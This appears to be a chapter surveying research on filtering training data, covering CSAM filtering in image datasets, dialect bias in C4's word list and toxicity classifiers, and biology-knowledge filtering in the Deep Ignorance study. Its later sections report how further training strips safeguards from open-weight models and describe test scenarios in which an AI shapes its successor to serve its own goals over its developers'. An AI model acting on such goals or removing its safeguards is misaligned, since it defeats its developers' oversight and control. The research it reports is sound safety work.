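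*Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026) tested more than 20 automatic methods of finding pictures of children. The methods found about 94% of them. In a dataset with 100 million pictures of children, a filter with that success rate would miss about six million. The researchers then trained image generators from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of two public datasets. Because making CSAM is a crime, they chose a harmless type of picture as a stand-in and compared how easily a user could obtain it from the generators.

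Filtering made the stand-in only modestly harder to produce. Creţu said this was "not hard enough to stop a determined user". The study found that filtering gave limited protection for closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, and none for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. Even a perfect filter would not protect open-weight models, because people can undo its effect by training the model further.

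The filter also changed generated images unrelated to abuse. When the researchers prompted for a mother, models trained on the original data often showed a woman with a baby. Models trained on the filtered data showed no babies, and the women looked older. Removing children from a dataset also removes many of the parents, toys and playgrounds that appear with them, so a developer who uses this filter gets a model that depicts family life less accurately.

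The study used a harmless stand-in, which may be easier or harder to produce than illegal material, and researchers can't legally check. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated CSAM, treats the effect of partial cleaning as an open question. It cites earlier research in which filtering reduced harmful abilities in both language models and image generators. Other work suggests that a generator needs a certain number of examples before it can combine two ideas, so a filter that removed 99.9% of the relevant pictures might do much better than one that removed 94%, though no one has shown this. In July 2026, a WebWire press release, *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, announced a way to test models for such abilities without generating illegal output, which could make direct evidence easier to get.

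Creţu's results are a strong argument against relying on filters, but they do not weaken the case for removing abuse images. Her team tested removing ordinary pictures of children, which is a much larger deletion. Removing the known CSAM took out 2,236 of LAION's 5.85 billion links and left the dataset no less useful. Everyone who downloads the cleaned list avoids copying those images, and the children in them are spared further circulation of their abuse, whether or not removal makes a model less capable of misuse.

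The case for removing all pictures of children is weaker. On a closed service, the extra effort needed to produce abuse images gives the company more chances to refuse a request or suspend an account, and may deter people who are only curious. Stability AI argues that removing unsafe content before training helps prevent a model from producing it, and its newer models make harmful images much harder to create. Other changes to those models may explain part of the improvement, though, and people who wanted explicit images could keep using the older version. A developer of a closed model might reasonably accept the side effects for a small gain in safety, but in an open-weight model the side effects would remain after someone had undone the protection.

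The United Kingdom has made it a crime to adapt an AI model to produce CSAM or to distribute such a model, and developing one carries a prison sentence of up to five years. The law covers altering open-weight models, which no dataset filter can prevent, but the police still have to find the people who do it. The IWF wants further legislation that would require companies to build safer models.

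## The word filter behind the C4 text dataset

LAION could match images against lists of known abuse material. Developers who want to remove abusive text have nothing equivalent, because the harm a word does depends on who writes it and why. Many have used lists of banned words anyway. The best-studied case is the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, a collection of English web pages that Colin Raffel and colleagues made to train the language model T5. They deleted every page that contained any word on their list. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) found in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* that this rule deleted 42% of the pages in African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, and 6.2% of the pages in "White-aligned" English.

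### How C4 was made

Raffel and colleagues started from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, the web archive that LAION also used. They dropped lines that had fewer than three words or no closing punctuation, which removed most menus and buttons. They also deleted pages with fewer than five sentences, pages of "lorem ipsum" placeholder text, and pages that a language detector rated less than 99% likely to be English. The table shows how much more the word list removed. A token is roughly a word.

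| Version | Pages | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All English pages in the snapshot | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| After every rule except the word list | 395 million | 198 billion |
| After the word list as well | 365 million | 156 billion |

The word list removed 7.6% of the pages but about 21% of the text. Deleted pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and surviving pages about 430. One likely reason is that a longer page has more chances to contain a banned word. If each word has a probability p of being on the list, a page of n words survives with probability

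(1 − p)ⁿ

If each word has a one in 10,000 chance of being on the banned list, a 430-word page passes the filter 96% of the time, a 5,000-word article 61% of the time, and an 80,000-word novel almost never. These figures are rough because banned words tend to cluster on the same pages.

The list was also designed for another purpose, which was to stop a search engine from suggesting offensive words as people typed. If a suggestion is missing there, the user only has to type for another second. The list contains "sex" as well as slurs, so C4's rule would delete a page that reported survey results by age and sex.

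### Whose pages the list removed

Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 deleted pages and used software to sort them into 50 groups with similar vocabulary. Only 16 groups, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Other groups were about science, medicine, law or politics. Some of the pages in the other 69% may still have been harmful, because a page about politics can also be full of abuse.

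They then checked whether pages that mentioned certain identities were more likely to disappear, using a measure called pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log [ P(mention and deletion) / (P(mention) × P(deletion)) ]

The measure is zero if pages with the mention are deleted as often as other pages, and positive if they are deleted more often. Of the 22 kinds of mention that Dodge and colleagues tested, pages mentioning sexual orientations, such as "lesbian" and "bisexual", were the most likely to be deleted. They also read a random sample of 50 deleted pages with the words "lesbian" or "gay". They judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be inoffensive or non-sexual, and several of these discussed same-sex marriage or dating. Most pages in the sample were therefore the kind that Raffel and colleagues wanted to remove.

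To compare dialects, Dodge and colleagues used a model that other researchers had built from 60 million tweets and US census data. The word list removed 32% of the pages that the model classed as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 7.2% of those it classed as "other". In the finished dataset, the model classed 97.8% of pages as White-aligned English and 0.07% as African American English.

The word list did not cause most of that imbalance. If 0.07% of the surviving pages were in African American English and the list had deleted 42% of such pages, their share beforehand was only about 0.11%. Much of the rest of the imbalance probably comes from who publishes web pages and which pages Common Crawl collects. About half of C4's pages were hosted in the United States. For every 10,000 pages hosted there, C4 had about three hosted in Nigeria, a country with tens of millions of English speakers.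 Many websites use servers abroad, so this comparison exaggerates the gap.

The dialect figures are also uncertain. The model that identified dialect was built from tweets, so it may misclassify web pages. It may label a page African American English partly because the page contains words on the list, which would inflate the 42%. It also misses Black authors who write in standard English. Still, the gap between 42% and 6.2% is so wide that these errors are unlikely to explain all of it.

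Harmful text without any banned words stayed in. Dodge and colleagues found that emotional words near "Jewish" in C4 were positive 73.2% of the time, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". A question-answering model built on T5 showed the same bias when they asked it questions such as which of two women was a bad driver. They don't claim to have shown that C4 caused the model's bias, but no list of obscenities would have removed it.

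### How toxicity classifiers misjudge dialects

A toxicity classifier is meant to judge a whole passage instead of single words. Its developers ask people to mark comments as toxic or harmless, then train a model to predict those marks. The model gives new text a score between 0 and 1, and a developer deletes everything above a chosen threshold. Google's sister company Jigsaw trained the best-known classifier, Perspective API, on comments from online forums. Jigsaw suggests thresholds between 0.3 and 0.9 in its documentation, depending on the purpose.

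Classifiers make fewer mistakes than word lists, but they make more mistakes on some groups' writing than on others'. The usual measure is the false-positive rate, the share of harmless texts that a classifier flags. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a classifier on each of five collections of labelled tweets. All five classifiers rated tweets in African American English as abusive substantially more often than tweets in standard English.

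The bias starts in the labels. *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (2021) compared labels by dialect in several collections. It reports that in the largest one labelled for toxicity, about 87,000 tweets, people had marked 84% of the tweets in African American English as toxic, against 26% of the rest. The tweets may have differed in content as well as dialect, so some of this gap could reflect real differences in toxicity. But *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes an experiment by Maarten Sap and colleagues in which labellers judged the same tweets with or without knowing their likely dialect. Those who knew the dialect were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive, so the difference came from the labellers.

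A later paper by Sap and colleagues, *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), found that people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. It suggests that people who don't speak the dialect may also find some of its words obscene, including slurs that Black speakers have reclaimed. The labellers' race made no difference to these ratings, so hiring a more diverse group may not be enough to fix the labels.

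Correct labels can still mislead a classifier. Many abusive comments target minorities, so words such as "gay" or "Muslim" appear often in the toxic examples, and a classifier may learn to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity. It might then flag a post that says "my gay uncle taught me to fish".

In both cases, the label is a proxy for harm, much as cost was a proxy for need in the health-care algorithm. Ceccon and colleagues found that faulty labels caused the most harm when a model could identify who belonged to the affected group, and a text classifier can detect dialect from the words. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, tried to remove that information by training a classifier to detect abuse while penalising it for relying on signs of African American English. This substantially reduced false positives for text in the dialect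 and barely affected overall accuracy.

### The same word list in 2026

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) notes that most developers still remove only a small amount of harmful text, using simple rules about particular web addresses or profanity. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested C4's word list alongside a list of slurs and two classifiers on English sentences from a 2024 Common Crawl snapshot.

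The comparison covered 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. The C4 list had flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people, 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people, 61.4% of those that mentioned women and 47.3% of those that mentioned men. The comparison leaves out sentences that passed all four filters, so these are not shares of all such sentences on the web. When a sentence about a transgender person was flagged, the C4 list was more likely than the other filters to have flagged it. The slur list flagged a slightly larger share of the sentences about cisgender people than of those about transgender people, since it has few words to do with transgender people.

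Two students also read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. One of the classifiers had flagged a sentence about how doctors examine warts. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters disagreed, so the true share of mistaken deletions may be much lower, and two readers are too few to represent public opinion. Of 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, a separate safety model marked 2,948 as abusive or demeaning to a group, though it may have been wrong about some of them.

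### How unequal errors change a dataset

Suppose a developer collects a million posts from parenting forums. A tenth of them are in a regional dialect in which parents affectionately use a coarse word for a naughty child. In both groups 5% of posts are abusive, and the developer's classifier catches 80% of those. Its false-positive rate is 4% for the majority dialect and 20% for the regional one, because its training comments contained the coarse word only as an insult. The share of a group's posts that the filter deletes is

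d = a × c + (1 − a) × f

where a is the share that is abusive, c the share of abuse that the classifier catches, and f the false-positive rate. This gives 7.8% for the majority dialect and 23% for the regional one.

| | Majority dialect | Regional dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Posts before filtering | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Abusive posts deleted | 36,000 | 4,000 |
| Harmless posts deleted | 34,200 | 19,000 |
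| Posts after filtering | 829,800 | 77,000 |

Abuse falls from 5% of the dataset to 1.1%, so a developer who measures only abuse will be satisfied with the filter. But the regional dialect's share also falls, from 10% to 8.5%. Of the dialect posts removed, 83% were harmless, compared with 49% for the majority. The filter was most likely to remove posts that used the coarse word affectionately, so a model trained on the remaining data will have seen the word mostly as an insult.

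A second filter with the same error rates, but whose mistakes were independent of the first's, would further reduce the regional dialect's share of the text, to 7.2%. A single filter with the removal rates that Dodge and colleagues measured for C4 would reduce it to 6.4%. The developer could set a higher threshold for the regional dialect, but this would need software to recognise the dialect, which would also make mistakes.

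### What biased labels do to a model

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, studied four methods of making GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, less toxic after pretraining. One fine-tuned the model on harmless comments, two used a second model to steer its word choice, and one generated ten replies and kept the least toxic. All four depended on the same collection of comments that people had marked as toxic or harmless.

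The researchers measured perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text badly:

perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) × Σ log p(wᵢ) ]

Here N is the number of words and p(wᵢ) is the probability the model predicted for each word. A model that gives every word a probability of one in 20 has a perplexity of 20. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority. As researchers strengthened the correction in another method, GPT-2's perplexity on African American English tweets rose from about three times its perplexity on White-aligned versions of the same tweets to almost 400 times.

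Nobody would release a model at that last setting, but people noticed the effect at milder ones too. Crowd workers found the corrected models' replies less toxic than the original GPT-2's, but the corrected models tended to change the subject when the prompt was in African American English. For staying on topic, the workers preferred the steered model that had done worst on perplexity only half as often on these prompts as on White-aligned ones.

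These experiments don't directly test filtering before pretraining, because GPT-2 had already learned from unfiltered text. The fine-tuned model is the closest comparison, and it was the only one that crowd workers did not rate as less fluent than the original. But Xu and colleagues trace the problem to labels that mark dialects and minorities as toxic, and such labels would also affect a classifier used to filter a pretraining set.

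### Less toxic output, weaker recognition

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested pretraining filters directly in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They trained 28 models with 1.5 billion weights each on different versions of C4 and the Pile, another public collection. Some versions left out text above a given Perspective toxicity score, one was filtered with C4's original word list, and one left out the least toxic text.

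They measured how often each model continued a prompt with toxic text. They also fine-tuned each model to recognise toxic text and tested it on four sets of examples. The table gives the results for C4 as percentage changes from a model trained without any toxicity filter.

| Text removed | Text left (%) | Toxic output | Recognition of toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic text | 92.2 | +15.6 | +1.4 |
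| Scores above 0.9 | 94.9 | −9.0 | −0.9 |
| Scores above 0.7 | 85.8 | −23.8 | −1.6 |
| Scores above 0.5 | 75.8 | −35.0 | −1.8 |
| Scores above 0.3 | 60.8 | −52.1 | −5.2 |
| Pages with a banned word | 78.6 | −25.6 | −1.8 |

Stricter filtering made the models' output less toxic but also made them worse at recognising toxicity, even after fine-tuning on labelled examples. Recognition matters because online platforms use such models to find abuse, and people who receive a lot of it depend on them. Strict filtering also made the models about 2% to 3% worse at answering questions on unrelated subjects, though Longpre and colleagues note that this may only be because the models had less text to learn from.

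The word list was also an inefficient way to reduce toxic output. It removed 21% of the text and cut toxic output by about a quarter, while the classifier achieved nearly the same reduction by removing 14%. On the Pile, the word list removed 29% of the text to achieve roughly the same reduction as the classifier, which removed 19%.

Longpre and colleagues used Perspective to filter the data and to judge the output. If Perspective treats a dialect as toxic, a model that has stopped writing in that dialect will seem to have improved. The drops in the table may therefore partly reflect the loss of harmless language. The models were also small by current standards. The team trained each one only once, so differences of a percentage point or less could be due to chance.

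They conclude that during pretraining, developers should worry less about whether a model produces toxic text and more about how well it recognizes such text, because later training can reduce toxic output. However, *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), which introduced one of the tests they used, found that this reduction has limits. Further training on harmless text made language models less likely to produce toxic text unprompted, but some prompts could still lead them to produce it.

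### Adding toxic text on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) went further and added toxic text. They trained small language models with about a billion weights on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 constant and varied 4chan's share of the mixture from 0% to 25%.

Their explanation starts from the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction v in a space of numbers. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap, and Li and colleagues measure a concept's overlap by its closest neighbour:

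Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

If a model's representation of toxicity overlaps heavily with that of, say, informal speech, suppressing one will also damage the other. In a toy model with 12 patterns and four dimensions, a rare pattern overlapped more with its neighbours than common ones did, and the overlap shrank as the researchers added examples of it. They reasoned that a model trained on plenty of abusive text might represent abuse more distinctly, which would make it easier to remove.

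The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on ToxiGen, a test about 13 minority groups. Steering here means pushing the model's internal activity away from the toxic direction as it generates text.

| Correction after pretraining | No 4chan | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
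| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training to prefer the better of two answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Without correction, the model trained partly on 4chan was more toxic than the model trained on C4 alone. With any of the corrections it was less toxic, and the benefit was usually greatest when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan. With strong steering, an automated attack that searches for prompts to make a model misbehave also succeeded less often, 38.5% of the time instead of 46%.

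The steering results are less impressive because strong steering also made the 4chan model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. When the two models had lost about the same amount of ordinary ability, the 4chan model was still far less toxic on ToxiGen but no better on RealToxicityPrompts. Li and colleagues had used ToxiGen's examples to study how the models represented toxicity, which may have helped on that test. The last row of the table is stronger evidence, because that correction also cut toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts from 29.7 to 13.0 with almost no loss of ordinary ability.

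It is unclear whether the result holds for much larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that it does not apply to every kind of data. In its experiments, removing individual words and phrases on a subject such as medicine made it easier to train the model to refuse questions on that subject.

### When filtering moves the harm to someone else

A filter helps most when nobody will correct the model after pretraining. A user who runs an open-weight model straight after pretraining gets whatever behaviour the model learned from its data. In Li and colleagues' experiment, that user would be better off with a model trained without the 4chan posts. A company that runs its own chatbot, corrects it after pretraining and checks its output has much less to gain from a strict filter, and it may want a model that recognises abuse well.

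Filters often benefit some people while harming others. A strict filter spares readers some slurs, but it can leave speakers of a minority dialect with a model that works less well for them, and targets of abuse with weaker moderation. Both groups include many of the people the filter was meant to protect. Adding 4chan posts may improve moderation, but it would not help the dialect speakers, whose recipes and medical questions would still be missing from the data.

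Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word lists to filter web data at all. Luccioni and Viviano, whom Longpre and colleagues cite, found hate speech and explicit material in web text even after filtering, and called for stronger filters. The two positions can be reconciled, since a better classifier could catch more abuse than C4's list while deleting fewer harmless pages.

Another option is to rewrite toxic passages. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that this substantially reduced a model's toxicity with little effect on its other abilities, but the rewritten text lost some sarcasm, emotion and style. A program that misclassifies a dialect as abuse might also translate it into standard English.

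### Recording what a filter removed

Raffel and colleagues published the scripts for making C4, but running them cost thousands of dollars. Dodge and colleagues put all three versions online, so anyone could compare them and developers could choose the one made without the word filter. They argue that documentation for a web dataset should describe what its makers left out as well as what they kept. A datasheet written from the finished dataset alone could not have included the 42% figure, because the filter had already removed the pages.

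Few developers publish anything similar. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) reviewed 55 technical reports and papers and found eight types of filter for harmful text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the filtering of its pretraining data in one paragraph, which lists the kinds of content removed but not how much of each was removed or whose it was. Stranisci and colleagues want developers to release their word lists, along with figures for how often those lists flag text about different groups. Researchers have also found ways to study filters from the outside. *AboutMe* (2024) used people's descriptions of themselves on their own websites to trace whose pages English filters remove.

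Such figures would let a developer notice a lopsided filter before training a model, when the threshold is still easy to change. They need to include the scores themselves as well as the tool's name, because the tool may not stay available. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day, after which nobody will be able to rerun it to check what it removed.

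## Removing biology texts before training in the Deep Ignorance study

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered pretraining data to keep language models from gaining knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights each, one on ordinary web text and the others on text with most documents on the subject removed. The models trained on filtered text scored lower on tests of that knowledge and about the same on general tests. They were also slow to acquire the knowledge when the researchers trained them further.

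The researchers worked at the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Stephen Casper, one of the two first authors, had argued in 2022 that researchers focused on existential risk should work on present-day problems. Here he and his colleagues applied data curation, a common remedy for present-day harms, to a possible future catastrophe.

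### Safeguards added after training

A company that runs a model on its own computers can screen what users ask and what the model answers. It can't do this when people download an open-weight model and run it themselves, so the only safeguards are those built into the weights.

Developers usually build safeguards into a model by fine-tuning it to refuse dangerous requests or by suppressing part of what it knows. Neither method removes much of what the model learned in pretraining, so further training can bring the knowledge back. O'Brien and colleagues report that in earlier studies, even safeguards designed to withstand further training failed within several hundred steps or fewer. Each step adjusts the weights once, after the model processes a batch of text. Developers cannot recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded, as the history of Stable Diffusion 1.5 showed. The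 researchers expected a model that had never learned the dangerous knowledge to be harder to misuse, because someone would have to teach it that knowledge from the beginning.

### A blocklist and a classifier

Deep Ignorance defined the unwanted subject using a public collection of 24,453 scientific documents, which other researchers had assembled as a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. A language model extracted technical terms from these documents to make a blocklist. A simple text search then checked every document in the pretraining data and kept those with fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the total.

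A second program, a classifier, could then classify the flagged documents by their whole content. For example, the blocklist would flag a farming website's page about sick cattle that contained two terms from the list, but the classifier could return it to the dataset. The classifier's training examples included documents that experts had labelled as either general biology or the unwanted kind. Building and running the filter added less than 1% to the computing needed for training, even when the researchers used both programs on all the data.

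Deep Ignorance compared a strong and a weak filter. The strong filter deleted every document the blocklist flagged, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42% of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage on higher-quality text. The weak filter was identical in the main stage but used the classifier in the final stage, where it deleted 4.96% of documents.

Both filters were designed to remove too much, and most of the documents they deleted were probably harmless. In another version, the researchers deleted a document only if the classifier rated it more likely than not to be the unwanted kind. That removed 0.94% of the documents in the main stage. By the classifier's estimate, almost nine in ten of the documents that the strong filter deleted in that stage were probably harmless. C4's word list also removed harmless documents, but here a developer can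 reduce the problem by using the classifier throughout.

### What the filtered models knew

The researchers replaced the text they deleted, so every model, filtered or not, learned from 550 billion tokens.

O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test whose questions relate to biological weapons but are meant to be harmless in themselves. Someone who always picks the longest of the four answers gets 46% right, so the researchers removed every question that three other language models could answer from the answer choices alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version with 1,076 questions, in which the model rated each possible answer separately and couldn't compare them. Guessing would score about 25% on either version.

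The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | No filter | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge, answers shown together | 43.0 | 34.0 | 35.4 |
| Hazardous knowledge, answers rated separately | 36.3 | 26.8 | 24.4 |
| Exam questions on 57 subjects | 44.9 | 44.8 | 43.2 |
| Everyday physical reasoning | 76.4 | 76.9 | 75.7 |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | 47.1 | 54.1 | 47.3 |
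| Choosing a sensible continuation | 55.8 | 55.8 | 55.9 |

Because a model that knows nothing still scores 25%, the useful measure is how much of the score above chance the filter removed:

share removed = (unfiltered score − filtered score) / (unfiltered score − 25)

For the strong filter, this gives 42% on the first test and 100% on the second. Good guessing may still raise scores on the first test, which would explain part of the difference, but the filtered models may also have kept some relevant knowledge. The gap between the two filters on the first test is too small to mean much, since chance could move a score on 868 questions by about three percentage points in either direction.

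General ability hardly changed. The models averaged 56.1% on the four general tests without a filter, 55.5% with the strong filter and 57.9% with the weak one. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one test, and with only one model for each filter, it may be due to chance variation in training. The comparison is also an easier test of filtering than a commercial product would be, because all of these models were well behind the best of their size. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model got about half of the original WMDP-Bio questions right, and used the rest of their computing budget for more filtering experiments.

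### Resistance to further training

The researchers then trained the finished models further on text about the removed subject, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. They compared the filtered models with unfiltered ones that had received a safeguard called circuit breaking after pretraining, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of hazardous text while leaving its processing of other text unchanged. Before the further training, circuit breaking and filtering had worked about equally well.

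Afterwards the filtered models held up much better. O'Brien and colleagues describe them as more than ten times as resistant as models with existing safeguards added after pretraining. When the researchers continued training on ordinary encyclopedia text, the filtered models' hazardous knowledge did not increase, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working. A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents could therefore remove a safeguard by accident.

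The resistance is modest in absolute terms. Three hundred million tokens is less than a thousandth of what the models were pretrained on, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred training steps could probably run many more. They think finding good text to train on would be harder. Making the WMDP tests and documents cost more than $200,000, and actually dangerous material would probably be harder to collect. Nobody has measured how much of it someone would need to misuse a model, so this part of the argument is a guess.

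In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) tested the same models in a much shorter experiment and found that the filtered models' advantage in resisting relearning could disappear. They argue that removing information does not guarantee slow relearning. Their results weaken the claim that filtering itself makes a model resistant, but not the finding that filtered models have less of the removed knowledge when people download them.

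### Information supplied at the time of use

Filtering training data can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with a language model's help and asked each one with and without a passage containing the answer. With the passage, the filtered models did well. This limits what filtering can achieve, since many products let a model search the web. The limit is less serious when a person has already found the passage, because they could read it without the model, although a model might still explain it or combine it with other sources.

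Circuit breaking made models worse at using such passages, so it complements filtering. A model with both defences did better across the tests than a model with only one, but none of the defences withstood every attack the researchers tried.

This limit can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. Much of the removed biology also has medical uses, so the company could sell everyone the same filtered model and give approved laboratories access to a database of the removed documents. The laboratories would lose little, and other customers would have a model that knew less about the dangerous parts of biology.

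The researchers also had a language model rewrite the documents on the unwanted subject to contain false information, then mixed these versions into the final stage of pretraining. This gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the models' scores on the hazardous-knowledge tests. The false documents may have taught the models enough of the subject's vocabulary to guess better.

### Whether larger models would behave alike

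O'Brien and colleagues studied one model size and left the effect of scale to future work. Two later papers provide some evidence on that effect, using ordinary medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The researchers trained models on filtered web text and measured how well they predicted medical writing.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. Filtering had a larger effect on the larger models. At the largest size, a model trained without medical documents was about as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing. When they removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents, the filtered model was only as good as an unfiltered one trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing, and its ability in the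 neighbouring subject of biology suffered less.

Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less further training, relative to their pretraining, to relearn the missing medical knowledge. At 1.8 billion weights, a model trained without medical documents needed only about 1.5 times as much further training as one with a safeguard added later. A model trained on data with only individual words removed needed about 13 times as much. Deep Ignorance also filtered whole documents and reported a much larger advantage, but it tested different knowledge, a different safeguard and a larger model.

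Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models with between 113 million and about one billion weights and found no sign that filtering alone resists retraining better in larger models. The smallest filtered model needed about 130,000 tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered one, and the largest needed about 100,000, far less than the 300 million tokens in Deep Ignorance. The main reason for the gap may be that Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as recovered when it could predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered model, and a model may learn the style of a subject long before it learns the facts.

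Glarou and Jaggi also tested an addition to filtering. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, they adjusted the model once to make it worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had removed. The largest model then needed about 2.1 million tokens to catch up, over 20 times as many as with filtering alone. For the smallest model, the factor was about three. General ability fell slightly, with a larger drop in biology than in subjects further from medicine.

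All of these models are much smaller than those that leading companies sell, and medicine is an imperfect stand-in for weapons knowledge. Medical text appears all over the web, while the dangerous material is rarer and more technical. That might make filtering easier, or it might mean that a few missed documents matter more. The same uncertainty applies to other kinds of model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) studies filtering in models that learn from protein sequences instead of sentences.

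### Anthropic's filter

Companies rarely publish experiments of this kind. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had the original idea for Deep Ignorance, told Fortune (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025) that most academic and non-profit groups can't afford them, and that the companies that can are "incredibly secretive". She pointed to OpenAI, which had said it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the pretraining data of an open-weight model. O'Brien and colleagues found several developers that mentioned such filters, but none that gave precise details of what they had removed or how they had checked the result.

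Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its own filtering experiment about a week after Deep Ignorance. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and pretrained models from scratch on the remaining data. Filtering lowered the score on questions from the WMDP test from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because, as in the calculation above, they count only the part of the score beyond the 25% expected from guessing. Tests of general knowledge, programming and prose showed no significant loss.

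Chen and colleagues' result is weaker than Deep Ignorance's. Filtering lowered the score by 2.9 percentage points, and the unfiltered model had not scored far above chance. They did not test whether the effect would survive further training, which they left for future work. That test matters most for open-weight models, though, and Anthropic keeps its weights private.

Deep Ignorance tested six filtering methods and scored five of them on documents that a language model had written for the purpose. A large Claude model that followed written instructions about what to flag scored best. It was too expensive to run on the whole dataset, so the study tried it as a second check on documents that a smaller classifier had flagged. The combination slightly increased the trained model's hazardous knowledge. Real web pages probably differed from the artificial documents, so a filter's score on them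 may be a poor guide to its effect on a real dataset.

### Text chosen to shape a model's conduct

Removing text from training data changes how a model behaves less reliably than it changes what the model knows. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion weights on web text treated in different ways. They fine-tuned the models to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned them again on school mathematics problems. The mathematics training weakened the refusals, although the problems were harmless. The researchers then measured how often each model complied with a harmful request.

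A model pretrained on ordinary web text complied 38.8% of the time, while one pretrained only on the text that a classifier had rated safest complied 43.8% of the time. The researchers suggest that a model can't learn how to respond to harmful material it has never seen, which resembles Longpre and colleagues' finding about recognising toxic text.

Adding text worked better. The rate fell to 33.6% when Maini and colleagues included unsafe passages rewritten to explain the danger. Adding invented dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request reduced it to 25.1%, and adding essays on why such requests are wrong reduced it to 20.0%. The researchers also added a warning tag to unsafe passages during pretraining, so that the finished model could steer away from similar text. Together, these measures reduced the rate to 8.4%.

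O'Brien and colleagues tested some of these models and found that the filtered ones did not consistently withstand further training better than the unfiltered ones. They speculate that filtering works for precise facts because a model can learn them from only a small share of its training documents. A model could pick up a tendency such as rudeness or obedience to harmful requests from many sources, because such tendencies don't depend on precise facts. This would explain why filtering biology texts helped while filtering toxic text sometimes backfired.

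*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) is a partial counterexample. The researchers asked whether models behave badly partly because they have read so much about AI systems that behave badly, from science fiction to safety research. They used the unfiltered Deep Ignorance model as a baseline and pretrained others of the same size. For one, they removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the data. For two others, they added millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems that behaved either well or badly.

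The test had 4,174 short scenarios, each with a choice between two actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the new system faithful to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any fine-tuning. The researchers based the invented documents on scenarios drawn from articles and held out those drawn from textbooks to see whether the effect would spread to them.

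| Pretraining text | Scenarios from articles (%) | Scenarios from textbooks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

Removing text reduced bad choices here, unlike in Maini and colleagues' experiment. The two results don't conflict directly, because Tice's team removed one subject and kept the rest of the web, while Maini's team kept only the safest text. A model's predictions about how an AI will behave may also be partly factual knowledge learned from a limited set of documents, which would make them easier to filter out than rudeness.

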